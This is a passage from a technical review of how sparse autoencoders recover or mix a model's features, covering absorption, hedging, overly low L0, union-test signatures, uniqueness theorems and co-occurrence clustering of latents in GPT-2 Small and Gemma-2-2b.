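With independent features, the two probabilities are equal and the latent is clean. The latent was clean in the experiment, and feature 2 appeared in the offset at 0.2, its overall frequency. In the parent-child case, feature 2 was on 20% of the time when its parent, feature 1, was on and never otherwise. The formula gives a share of 0.2 for this case, and the measured share was about 0.25. When feature 2 was on 20% of the time with feature 1 and 10% of the time without it, the latent contained a positive share of feature 2. When those two percentages were swapped, the share was negative.

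A higher $\lambda$ removed hedging only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a latent that mixes in some of feature 2 also fires on some inputs that contain feature 2 alone, which increases the penalty. No such inputs exist when feature 2 is a child of feature 1, and when the correlation is negative, the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. An SAE with two latents recovered both features when they were merely correlated, positively or negatively.

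Widening an SAE therefore worsens absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty, but reduces hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error. A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging, because its smallest group of latents is in effect a very narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2b by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and measuring how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. They found some hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536.

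### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still be too sparse. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per input over a batch but lets the number vary between inputs.

Their small test has five features, each on 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is correlated with the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features drifted from their correct directions, each gaining a positive or negative component of feature 0 that matched the sign of the correlation. The cause resembles hedging, in that an SAE that can't use a latent for every feature present can lower its error by mixing correlated features into the latents it does use.

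A larger test had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures of features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. The SAE trained at 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as is common practice, would have discarded the SAE with the true features.

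Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct latents are not even a local minimum of the expected error. The problem is therefore the loss, unlike in the experiment with 75% single-feature inputs, where the loss was lower for the parts but training failed to find them. Gradually lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

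They also conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If so, some latents in SAEs trained on real models may be mixtures because of how researchers trained the SAE, regardless of what the model represents.

### The union test

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, test composition through activations instead of decoder directions. They call the set of latents active on an input its *signature*. Let $S_i$ be the signature when only feature $i$ is on, $S_j$ the signature when only feature $j$ is on, and $S_{ij}$ the signature when both are. If latents compose as parts, $S_{ij}$ should equal the union $U_{ij} = S_i \cup S_j$. Three scores measure how close it comes:

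$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U_{ij}|}{|S_{ij} \cup U_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U_{ij}|}{|U_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U_{ij}|}{|S_{ij}|}$$

Recall falls when expected latents are missing, and precision falls when unexpected ones appear. The Jaccard score falls in both cases. For example, if feature $i$ activates latents 1 and 2, feature $j$ activates latent 3, and the two together activate only latents 1 and 3, then precision is 1, while recall and the Jaccard score are both 2/3.

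The small setup has 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions. Each feature is active in 20% of inputs, independently of the others, and always at strength 1. Bolik and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 8 to 100 latents and averaged the scores over all pairs of features. Most scores were between 0.8 and 1.0.

That is a good result, but an SAE can average 0.8 and still have some composed latents. Chanin's SAE with eight latents has a composed latent for one of its six pairs. All three scores for that pair are 0 because the latent that fires is in neither single-feature signature. If the other five pairs scored 1, the average would still be 0.83.

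In the small setup, narrow SAEs trained on 10 features scored worst. Their recall fell while precision stayed close to 1. Composed latents would have lowered precision too, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. Bolik and colleagues suggest hedging as the cause, but this is doubtful for features that fire independently, since Chanin and colleagues found a clean latent in that case.

Bolik and colleagues then scaled up to 1,000 dimensions, 500 to 5,000 features, and widths from 20 to 10,000. Scores were poor when the width was far below the number of features and rose sharply as it approached that number. With 5,000 features, scores were already high at some widths below 5,000.

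For a third setup, they took up to 2,500 nearly perpendicular directions from a real SAE's decoder. Scores were worst at intermediate widths, around 200 latents, where both missing and unexpected latents were common. Scores could be high again in much narrower SAEs, but Bolik and colleagues warn against reading this as success, because a very narrow SAE may give many different inputs the same few latents. In the extreme case, an SAE whose latents are always on would score 1 on every measure.

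The test inputs also differ from the training inputs. With 100 features that are each on 20% of the time, a training input has 20 active features on average, while a test input has one or two. Only about one of the 15 million training inputs would have had two or fewer. High scores in this setup therefore show that signatures combine well on nearly empty inputs, but they may combine less well on typical ones. This concern does not apply to the setup with 10 features, where an average of two are on. Bolik and colleagues report similar results when features were on more or less often. When they tested adjectives and nouns in real models, signatures were much less stable.

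### Three features out of 3,200

A synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* seems to contradict these results. Its 3,200 features had random directions in 100 dimensions and activated independently, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct width and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

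When all 3,200 features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of them. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three types explained about 67% of the variance in the data. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

The paper attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents, which leaves less freedom to find other solutions. This explanation is only a conjecture, and it is a little surprising because the number of features present varies from input to input (with a standard deviation of about 4.5), and BatchTopK can follow that variation while TopK can't.

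The test is probably so hard for the other types because the features are crowded into 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude. Suppose 20 features are on, each at strength 1, and an encoder measures the activation vector along the direction of an absent feature. The small overlaps add up to a random value with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 absent features will then measure above 1, the average value for a feature that is present.

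By the same rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 highest values belong to features that are present. A TopK SAE that measured features this way would activate mostly the wrong latents, even if every decoder direction were correct. The 99.9% score measures directions and is weak evidence about signatures, which a study of co-occurrence relies on. The union test has the opposite limitation, because it compares signatures without checking whether any latent points along a true feature.

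In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other SAE types 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This resembles Till's prediction that rare features would lack latents, but the features here are independent, so common pairs can't be the reason. On Gemma-2-2b, TopK did no better against the random baselines than the other types, and the paper calls TopK's success on synthetic data an artefact of the simple setup.

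*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a less crowded test with more realistic dependence between features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, parent-child relationships and large differences in frequency. On average, 34 features are active at once, few enough in 768 dimensions that an absent feature should rarely be mistaken for a present one. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than features too.

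F1 measures how well each latent matches its closest feature. It combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a latent that fires exactly when its feature is on. Among the SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best average, about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method could recover most of the information, and the SAEs missed some of it. The SAE average also leaves out the many features that have no latent.

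As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, the SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents became somewhat worse, with F1 falling slightly. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

### When the amount carries the meaning

The union test and F1 both record only whether a latent is on. *Order by Scale* (2025) describes a small transformer that has to represent the order of its inputs and does so with a weighted sum of vectors. Roughly, "A then B" and "B then A" use the same two directions in different proportions. If an SAE had one latent for A and one for B, both orders would turn on the same two latents, and neither measure could distinguish them.

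*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) reports on SAEs trained on this kind of model, which copies an ordered pair of inputs. In one SAE, a single latent's activation had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value.

Scaling that latent's activation up or down made the model swap the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, or 77.8% of the outputs where the latent was active. The latent was therefore active in about 64% of outputs, so knowing only that it is active gives little information. The intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model's output depends on how strongly the latent is active. This result so far covers only one latent in a toy transformer.

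SAEs can also miss a composition that a model uses. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that learns facts such as who lives where. For each fact, the first layer writes an "address" that is close to the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector. The second layer uses the address to find the answer. Linear probes read the full address with 100% accuracy, and altering the address made the model retrieve the wrong fact. SAEs trained on the same activations had no clean latent for the full address, even though the model solved the task perfectly when their reconstructions replaced the original activations.

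Because the address is nearly a sum, the missing latents are a failure only if the SAEs should have learned a local code.

### Settings and outcomes

In this table, width is the number of latents compared with the number of true features.

| Test | Dependence | Width | Sparsity | SAE type | Metric | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Random correlations | 1–8 times the features | $\lambda$ about 0.03–0.3, higher for wider SAEs | ReLU | Closest decoder direction | Nearly full recovery; surplus latents not scored |
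| *Toy Models of Feature Absorption* | Child only with parent | 4 for 4 | L1 | ReLU | Directions and activations | Absorption; full recovery with tied weights |
| Chanin's spare latents | None | 8 for 4 | L1 | ReLU | Directions and activations | One composed latent; none with tied weights |
| Chanin and colleagues | None, child, or correlation | 1 for 2 | L1 | ReLU | Decoder direction | Clean if independent; otherwise usually a mixture |
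| *Sparse but Wrong* | Random correlations | Enough for all 50 | L0 of 5, 11 or 18 (true value 11) | BatchTopK | Decoder directions | Recovery at 11; all latents mixed at 5, some at 18 |
| Bolik and colleagues, small | None | 8–100 for 10–100 | L1 | ReLU | Union test | Mostly 0.8–1.0; recall lower in narrow SAEs |
| Bolik and colleagues, large | None | 20–10,000 for 500–5,000 | L1 | ReLU | Union test | Poor if far too narrow, high once wide enough |
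| *Sanity Checks* | None, but very crowded | 3,200 for 3,200 | L0 of 20 (true value 20) | BatchTopK, TopK | Cosine similarity above 0.8 | 3 features with BatchTopK, 99.9% with TopK |
| *SynthSAEBench* | Correlations and hierarchy | 4,096 for 16,384 | L0 of 15–45 (true value 34) | Five types | F1 of each latent | At best about 0.88 (Matryoshka) |

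## When the parts can be recovered in principle

Suppose a language model has one feature for trees and one for sidewalks, and the two activate together in the same proportion in every text. The activation vectors then contain only the sum $w_{\text{tree}} + w_{\text{sidewalk}}$. Adding any vector to the tree direction and subtracting it from the sidewalk direction leaves this sum unchanged. No method that works from activations can therefore separate the two features, even with a wider SAE or more data of the same kind.

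If the two features always occur together but their strengths vary, the activation vectors fill the wedge between the two directions. Any pair of directions in the same plane whose wedge contains this one can also rebuild every vector from two non-negative latents. Sparsity alone can't distinguish between these pairs, although a method for finding independent coordinates might.

Features therefore have to occur apart at least sometimes. How often, and in what combinations, is the subject of several theoretical papers from 2026.

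### Atoms and rival descriptions

Peng and colleagues start from a postulate, which is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. A model has $M$ feature directions, called atoms, and every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of them with non-negative strengths. The matrix $A$ of atom directions must also satisfy

$$\lVert A v \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

for some constant $\gamma > 0$ and every list of numbers $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Two codes that each use $K$ atoms differ in at most $2K$ places, so this separation condition guarantees that different codes never give the same activation vector.

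The atoms must also occur in enough combinations, a condition called $K$-richness. For $K = 2$, every pair of atoms must occur together in infinitely many different proportions. Features that are simply on or off don't satisfy this condition, because each pair occurs in only one proportion.

Peng and colleagues prove three results about any other dictionary (a set of latents with their decoder directions) that also satisfies the separation condition and reconstructs every activation vector exactly. Such a dictionary must use at least $K$ latents on some input. If it has $M$ latents and never uses more than $K$ at once, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it must use at least $2K$ on some input. They verified their theoretical results in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs.

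The case $K = 2$ shows most easily why the dictionary is unique. Inputs that contain only trees and sidewalks lie in one plane, and inputs that contain only trees and cars lie in another. Another dictionary that uses two latents at a time can reach only finitely many planes, which can't cover a new plane unless one of them coincides with it. So one pair of its latents must span the tree–sidewalk plane, and another pair must span the tree–car plane. These planes meet in a line, the tree direction. By the separation condition, the two pairs must therefore share a latent, which must lie on that line. If trees never occurred without sidewalks, only one plane would contain the tree direction, and there would be no second plane to intersect it with.

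A local code with fifteen latents describes each of Olah's coloured shapes with one latent, while a code with one latent for each of the eight parts needs two. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to rich data. The coloured shapes are not rich, because red and blue never occur in the same shape. If red and circle also have the same strength whenever they occur together, they appear in only one proportion.

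When the atoms' directions are chosen at random, Peng and colleagues show that the cost of a smaller dictionary is usually far more than double. With $d$ dimensions, an exact dictionary with $M'$ latents needs at least

$$1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M - M'}{M}$$

of them on some input. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, leaving out 10% of the latents would mean using at least 78 at once, however few atoms each input contains.

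### Recovery with too few latents

Real SAEs probably have fewer than $M$ latents, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' *recovery principle* covers this case. It requires that, for any two atoms, each occurs without the other in at least some fixed share of its appearances. In the "sidewalktree" example, the tree must sometimes appear without its sidewalk. The strengths must also vary smoothly, and the SAE must be allowed the right number of active latents, $K$.

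Let $p_i$ be how often atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these frequencies over all atoms except the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The SAE then has a latent that points close to the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the condition covers more atoms, starting with the most common. If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, for example, quadrupling the width doubles the guaranteed number.

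The guarantee is much too weak to apply to a real SAE, because $C$ depends on $K$. For $K = 32$, which Peng and colleagues used for their smaller SAEs, the constant in the proof exceeds $10^{2900}$. Since no frequency exceeds 1, the omitted atoms would need frequencies of practically zero. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and their simulations recovered a far larger share of the atoms than it guarantees. The principle is better read as a prediction about what happens as SAEs grow than as a guarantee about any one SAE.

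A parent feature and its child break the rule about occurring apart, since "dog" never occurs without "animal". Peng and colleagues prove a version for this case too, but it guarantees only when the latents fire, not where they point. If $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the parent's and child's directions, and $z_p$ and $z_c$ their strengths, then

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

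for any $\lambda$. The child's direction can therefore contain any amount of the parent's without changing the reconstruction. With $\lambda \ge 0$, both latents still fire on the correct inputs.

Absorption corresponds to $\lambda = -1$ when the parent and child both have strength 1. The parent's latent is then inactive, and the parent's direction is added to the child's. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, in which case absorption would require the parent's latent to have a negative activation. This assumption did not hold in Chanin's first absorption experiment, where every strength was 1.

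### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on Gemini-embedding-2 and Llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors.

A latent counted as persistent if each larger SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions persisted through all five larger sizes. Matching latents by their activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. These results are good evidence against the view that wider SAEs simply replace broad latents with narrower ones.

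This result is weaker evidence that the persistent latents are parts. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so a composed latent in the small SAE could count as persistent even if a larger SAE had only the separate parts. Peng and colleagues also tried other thresholds and a stricter matching method, but even a high threshold would not exclude a combination so common that SAEs of every size learn it.

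They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions had matches across collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, the median was 1% and the maximum was 15%. The SAE directions are evidently less tied to a particular dataset than the principal components, but SAEs trained on collections that share common combinations would also share composed latents.

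The most surprising prediction was that parent features lost as an SAE grows should return when it grows further. Peng and colleagues tracked the Gemini latent that best detected the prefix "a" at each SAE width. At a width of 512, the best latent fired on 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab" and 88% of those with "ap". At 2,048, it fired on only 24% and 34%, and at 131,072, on 95% and 93%.

The return of the parent can't be attributed to width alone, however, because the number of active latents also changed. The SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents had 32 active at a time, while the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may be mainly a result of too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic results.

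All these SAEs were trained on embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues name activations inside a language model as the natural next test, and Clarke and colleagues studied these.

### Composed latents as molecules

Peng and colleagues call a latent whose direction combines several atoms a "molecule". Suppose a model has an atom for pets, one for dogs and one for cats, and every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. An SAE with only one latent for these atoms learns mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. With two latents, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no single latent fires for all pets. With three, it can learn the pet, dog and cat atoms separately.

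This sequence would explain the lost prefix. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent for "ab" mixed 0.85 of an "ab" atom with 0.36 of an "a" atom. The "a" atom was still in the SAE, spread across latents for longer prefixes. The "ab" latent would also count as persistent, because its similarity to the "ab" atom is about 0.85 if the two atoms are roughly perpendicular.

In another example, one latent in a Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents fired on the word "transform", on questions about the Transformers franchise, on electrical transformers and on geometric transformations. The largest SAE had separate latents for these.

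Peng and colleagues call these results "illustrative" and leave a systematic test to later work. They have no independent list of atoms, so they treat the latents of their largest SAE as atoms. These latents therefore count as pure by definition, even if a larger SAE would break them up. The decompositions show that the directions in a small SAE can be written as sums of directions in a large one, but we would also expect this if both SAEs contained composed latents of different sizes.

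The molecular account predicts that latents for "pet and dog" and "pet and cat" should have similar decoder directions because they share an atom, even though they fire on different texts. Separate latents for "pet" and "dog" should fire together but need not have similar directions. Among the latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072, as the account predicts. The larger SAE again had twice as many active latents.

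### How much mixing is optimal

Uniqueness results describe what an exact dictionary must look like. A narrow SAE has to accept some error, and then a mixed latent may be the best one available. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, calculate when this happens. The rate is the average number of active latents, or L0, and the distortion is the average squared error. They define polysemanticity as

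$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(d_i, w_\ell)\Big)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $w_\ell$ is the direction of feature $\ell$. A latent that points along one feature contributes 0 to the sum, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular features contributes 0.5.

Requiring a lower $P$ can never improve the best rate available at a given distortion, since it only shrinks the set of permitted SAEs. This holds for any data. To find out how large the cost is, Mencattini and colleagues assume that features are perpendicular and either on or off, that each latent's direction is a plain sum of features, and that the SAE has no offsets. In an SAE whose latents each stand for one feature,

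$$\text{rate} + \text{distortion} = \text{average number of features present}$$

because every feature present either activates a latent or adds 1 to the squared error. If inputs contain two features on average, dropping the latent for a feature that is on 30% of the time changes the rate from 2 to 1.7 and the distortion from 0 to 0.3. A composed latent gets around this exchange by reconstructing two features while adding only 1 to the rate.

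Their smallest example has three features and an SAE with two latents, both of which may be active at once. One option is to represent features 2 and 3 separately and leave out feature 1. Another is to use one latent for "1 and 2 together" and the other for feature 3. Regrouping the terms in their condition, the mixed SAE has the lower error when

$$P(1 \text{ and } 2) > P(2 \text{ without } 1)$$

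Mixing is better when feature 1 is present in more than half of the inputs that contain feature 2. An SAE can also use both latents for this pair, one for the combination and one for feature 2 alone, and leave feature 3 without a latent. This is better than the separate latents when features 1 and 2 occur together without 3 more often than 3 occurs without both of them.

Mencattini and colleagues emphasise that these conditions depend on joint occurrence, not correlation. If features 1 and 2 are independent and each is on 60% of the time, they occur together in 36% of inputs, while feature 2 occurs without feature 1 in 24%. The mixed latent has the lower error even though the correlation is zero. If feature 1 occurs only when feature 2 does, and in just 40% of those inputs, the features are correlated but the separate latents are better.

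This conclusion seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that a single latent stays clean when features are independent. The results differ because their decoder had an offset, which supplied the other feature's average and so left the latent clean. Without an offset, a latent that fires whenever feature 2 is on can lower the error by adding feature 1 at its average strength on those inputs, which is $P(1 \mid 2)$.

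Because SAEs normally have a decoder offset, correlation predicts mixing caused by too few latents better than joint occurrence does. Joint occurrence matters more when the sparsity penalty causes the mixing, as with the composed latent in Chanin's SAE with spare latents.

In a simulation with 20 features in six dimensions, Mencattini and colleagues found, as expected, that SAEs with purer latents needed more active latents or had larger errors. They conclude that reducing polysemanticity at the same rate and distortion requires changing the training data. This follows if the SAE is already optimal under their assumptions. The experiments with high learning rates, tied weights and gradual changes in L0 concern SAEs that may not be close to that optimum.

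Calculating the polysemanticity score requires knowing the true features, so nobody can calculate it for a language model. Mencattini and colleagues tested whether nine existing measures could replace it, using SAEs trained on Gemma activations. They checked whether each measure indicated less mixing when an SAE had a looser limit on rate and distortion, and none clearly did. A measure based on explanations written and judged by a language model indicated more mixing under the looser limit in 89% of comparisons between TopK SAEs. This is not decisive evidence against the measures, because the theorem concerns the least mixed SAE possible within each limit, and a trained SAE may be more mixed than that.

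### Bad directions or a bad encoder

Even when the parts are identifiable, an SAE can miss them because its decoder directions are wrong or because its encoder activates the wrong latents for an input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these errors when features appear in new combinations.

The activation vectors were sums of random directions, with strengths between 0 and 1. During training, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list. In the test on new combinations, it occurred only with features from the second half. A latent that represented feature 1 together with the features it occurred with in training would do badly on this test.

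An SAE encoder makes one pass through a layer of weights. The alternative is to solve a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector $x$:

$$\min_{z}\; \tfrac12\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $D$ contains the decoder directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA, which starts from zero and adjusts all the activations repeatedly until they settle. It does not learn from training data, so it can't pick up habits about which features go together.

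A one-pass encoder is at a disadvantage when many features share a small space. In a comparison by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, an iterative method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover 100 active features out of a million, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. An SAE's encoder adds only a simple nonlinearity to a linear readout, so it would be reasonable to suspect the encoder first when an SAE fails to recover features.

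To test this, they ran FISTA with three sets of directions. With the true directions, which they call the oracle, it recovered the features almost perfectly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. A classifier using the recovered activations was about 97% accurate on new combinations. The activation vectors therefore contained the necessary information, and new combinations did not by themselves prevent recovery.

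The trained SAE recovered the true features poorly mostly because of the directions it had learned. When FISTA replaced only its encoder, leaving those directions unchanged, the average correlation between the true features and their best-matching latents stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4. It should have risen sharply if the encoder had been the main problem. When FISTA alternated with a method that learned new directions from the data, the correlation was about 0.75 to 0.95 in the smaller tests.

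The encoders were also poor. With 5,000 features, of which 10 were active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, and fewer than 1% of them were correct. An appendix describes consistent but partial gains from replacing the encoder, with the largest gains on new combinations. TopK was the exception to the bad directions at small scale, since with 100 features its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones.

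The results for large numbers of features are harder to interpret because the main experiments used only 5,000 training examples. With 5,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appeared in about ten examples. Both the SAEs and the alternating method failed to find the directions, but this may be due more to the shortage of data than to either method. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried up to 100,000 examples with 100 features. The alternating method was almost perfect from 1,000 examples onward, while the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at correlations of about 0.35 to 0.45.

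They also compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks using activations from Gemma-2-2b. Average classifier accuracy was 95.8% with the alternating method and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. These tasks did not hold out any combinations, so they do not show whether bad directions cause failures on new combinations in a language model.

Even when the data determine the parts uniquely, a particular kind of SAE may be unable to find them. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that a latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK SAE can draw more flexible boundaries, but it gives every input the same number of active latents, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

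### Back to the two-by-two data

These conditions help explain the experiment in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, where two colours and two shapes lay in a plane. When the amplitudes are independent, the data meet the co-occurrence conditions, because each colour appears without a given shape half the time, every input has exactly two features, and the features' strengths vary smoothly.

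However, the separation condition fails. With $K = 2$, it requires any four feature directions to be linearly independent, but a plane can contain at most two independent directions. The two colours also point in opposite directions and cancel. The four diagonal latents can therefore reconstruct every input exactly with at most two active, as the four parts can. The conditions of the uniqueness theorem would rule out such an alternative.

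The intersection argument cannot isolate $x_1$ in the toy network, because the inputs with $x_1$ and $y_1$ lie in the same plane as the inputs with $x_1$ and $y_2$. If the network had enough dimensions to give the four features perpendicular directions, these inputs would lie in two different planes that met only along $x_1$. The parts would then be the only four latents that could reconstruct every input exactly with two active at a time. The diagonal latents would fail whenever the two amplitudes differed. In the toy network's plane, a neighbouring diagonal latent corrects the balance between the amplitudes, but with perpendicular directions it would add a colour or shape that the input does not contain.

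Adding dimensions would not make the parts recoverable in the experiment with equal amplitudes. The two parts of each pair would still occur in a single fixed proportion, so four latents, one for each pair, would reconstruct all the data with only one active at a time, and a description in terms of the parts would be longer.

Single-feature inputs help in a different way, by making the parts sparser on average than the diagonals. The diagonals still describe the plane exactly, but they need two active latents for an input that the parts describe with one. When 75% of inputs have a single feature, the average number of active latents is 1.25 for the parts and 2 for the diagonals. The uniqueness theorem limits only the largest number of latents active on any input, so it does not reflect this difference.

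In the plane, the SAEs learned the wrong directions. A diagonal latent could not represent a single colour even with a different encoder. Given the true directions, FISTA would recover the colours and shapes.

The condition from Mencattini and colleagues also shows why two sets of two are a borderline case. If the features were perpendicular and had fixed strengths, a narrow SAE would benefit from merging a colour and a shape when the colour accompanied the shape more than half the time. With two equally common colours, each accompanies a given shape exactly half the time. With ten, each accompanies it only a tenth of the time, so merging is clearly worse than not merging.

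## Building clusters of latents that fire together

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one as they do in toy models. Clarke and colleagues instead grouped latents that fire on the same token unusually often. They published their code, and the procedure is simple enough to repeat on any SAE, but several of its settings affect how many clusters it finds and which latents they contain.

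### Recording the active latents

Clarke and colleagues used existing SAEs. For GPT-2 Small, they used seven on layer 8, with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152, and also looked at layer 0. For Gemma-2-2b, they used SAEs on layers 0, 12, 18 and 21 from Gemma Scope, a public collection. The two sets differ in SAE type as well as in model, so it is unclear which of these caused differences in the results, such as Gemma's clusters being generally less interpretable.

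They then ran text through the model in batches of 4,096 tokens and recorded which latents were active on each token. Their GPT-2 Small sample had 2.048 million tokens. In the wider SAEs, about 30 latents were active on an average token, or 435 pairs firing together. But 49,152 latents form 1.2 billion pairs, so the average pair would fire together less than once in the whole sample. If two latents in such an SAE never fire together, they may be negatively correlated or may simply be rare.

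For GPT-2 Small, a latent counted as active only if its activation was above 1.5. This threshold reduces noise, but it treats activations of 1.6 and 16 alike and ignores an activation of 1.4. A latent that usually fires at 2 will lose many more of its activations than one that usually fires at 20. Weak activations can also matter, as in Chanin's toy model of partial absorption, where the parent's latent fired only weakly alongside the child's. A threshold could easily hide that kind of co-occurrence.

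Many latents fire on the marker that begins Gemma's input, so latents with nothing else in common fire together there. Clarke and colleagues therefore ignored this marker, along with the end-of-text and padding markers, when counting how often Gemma's latents fire together. The GPT-2 Small SAEs did not have this problem because they were trained without the beginning marker. Ignoring the markers also discards any real structure on them, but the loss is small.

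### Jaccard similarity and what it misses

A few latents are active on a very large number of tokens, and in a raw count they would appear to go with almost everything. Clarke and colleagues corrected for this with Jaccard similarity. If latent $i$ is active on $n_i$ tokens, latent $j$ on $n_j$, and both on $n_{ij}$, then

$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$$

Suppose two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and fire together on 0.5%. Then 1.5% of tokens activate at least one of them, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. If the latents were independent, they would fire together on only 0.01% of tokens, so this pair fires together 50 times as often as it would by chance.

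Suppose a "dog" latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, always within the 5% on which an "animal" latent fires. The two fire together 20 times as often as they would by chance (on 0.1% of tokens instead of 0.005%), but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1/5, or 0.02. Two latents' Jaccard similarity can never exceed the rarer one's frequency divided by the more common one's.

Jaccard similarity gives low scores to pairs in which one latent's tokens include all of the other's. This is partly deliberate, because Clarke and colleagues wanted to discount such pairs. But the choice is awkward for a study of composition, since an SAE that represents a dog with an "animal" latent and a "dog" latent is using a compositional code.

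If a hub's spokes never fire together, each one overlaps with a different part of the hub's tokens, so their Jaccard similarities with the hub add up to at most 1. With seven spokes, the average similarity is at most 0.14. Clarke and colleagues found a weekday cluster with one hub and seven spokes, so the procedure must have accepted links of 0.14 or weaker in that SAE. For a parent latent with fifty children that never fire together, the average would be at most 0.02, and the procedure would probably leave most of the children out of the cluster.

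Jaccard similarity also doesn't correct for chance. Two independent latents that are each active on 10% of tokens score 0.05, which is higher than the score for "dog" and "animal". If each were active on half of all tokens, they would score 0.33, the same as the first pair.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared Jaccard similarity with several alternatives. One is the overlap coefficient, which divides the joint count by the rarer latent's count. Another is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. With $p_i$, $p_j$ and $p_{ij}$ as the corresponding fractions of tokens, it is

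$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

The table applies these measures to the examples above.

| Measure | 1% and 1%, together 0.5% | "Dog" 0.1% within "animal" 5% | 10% and 10%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0 |
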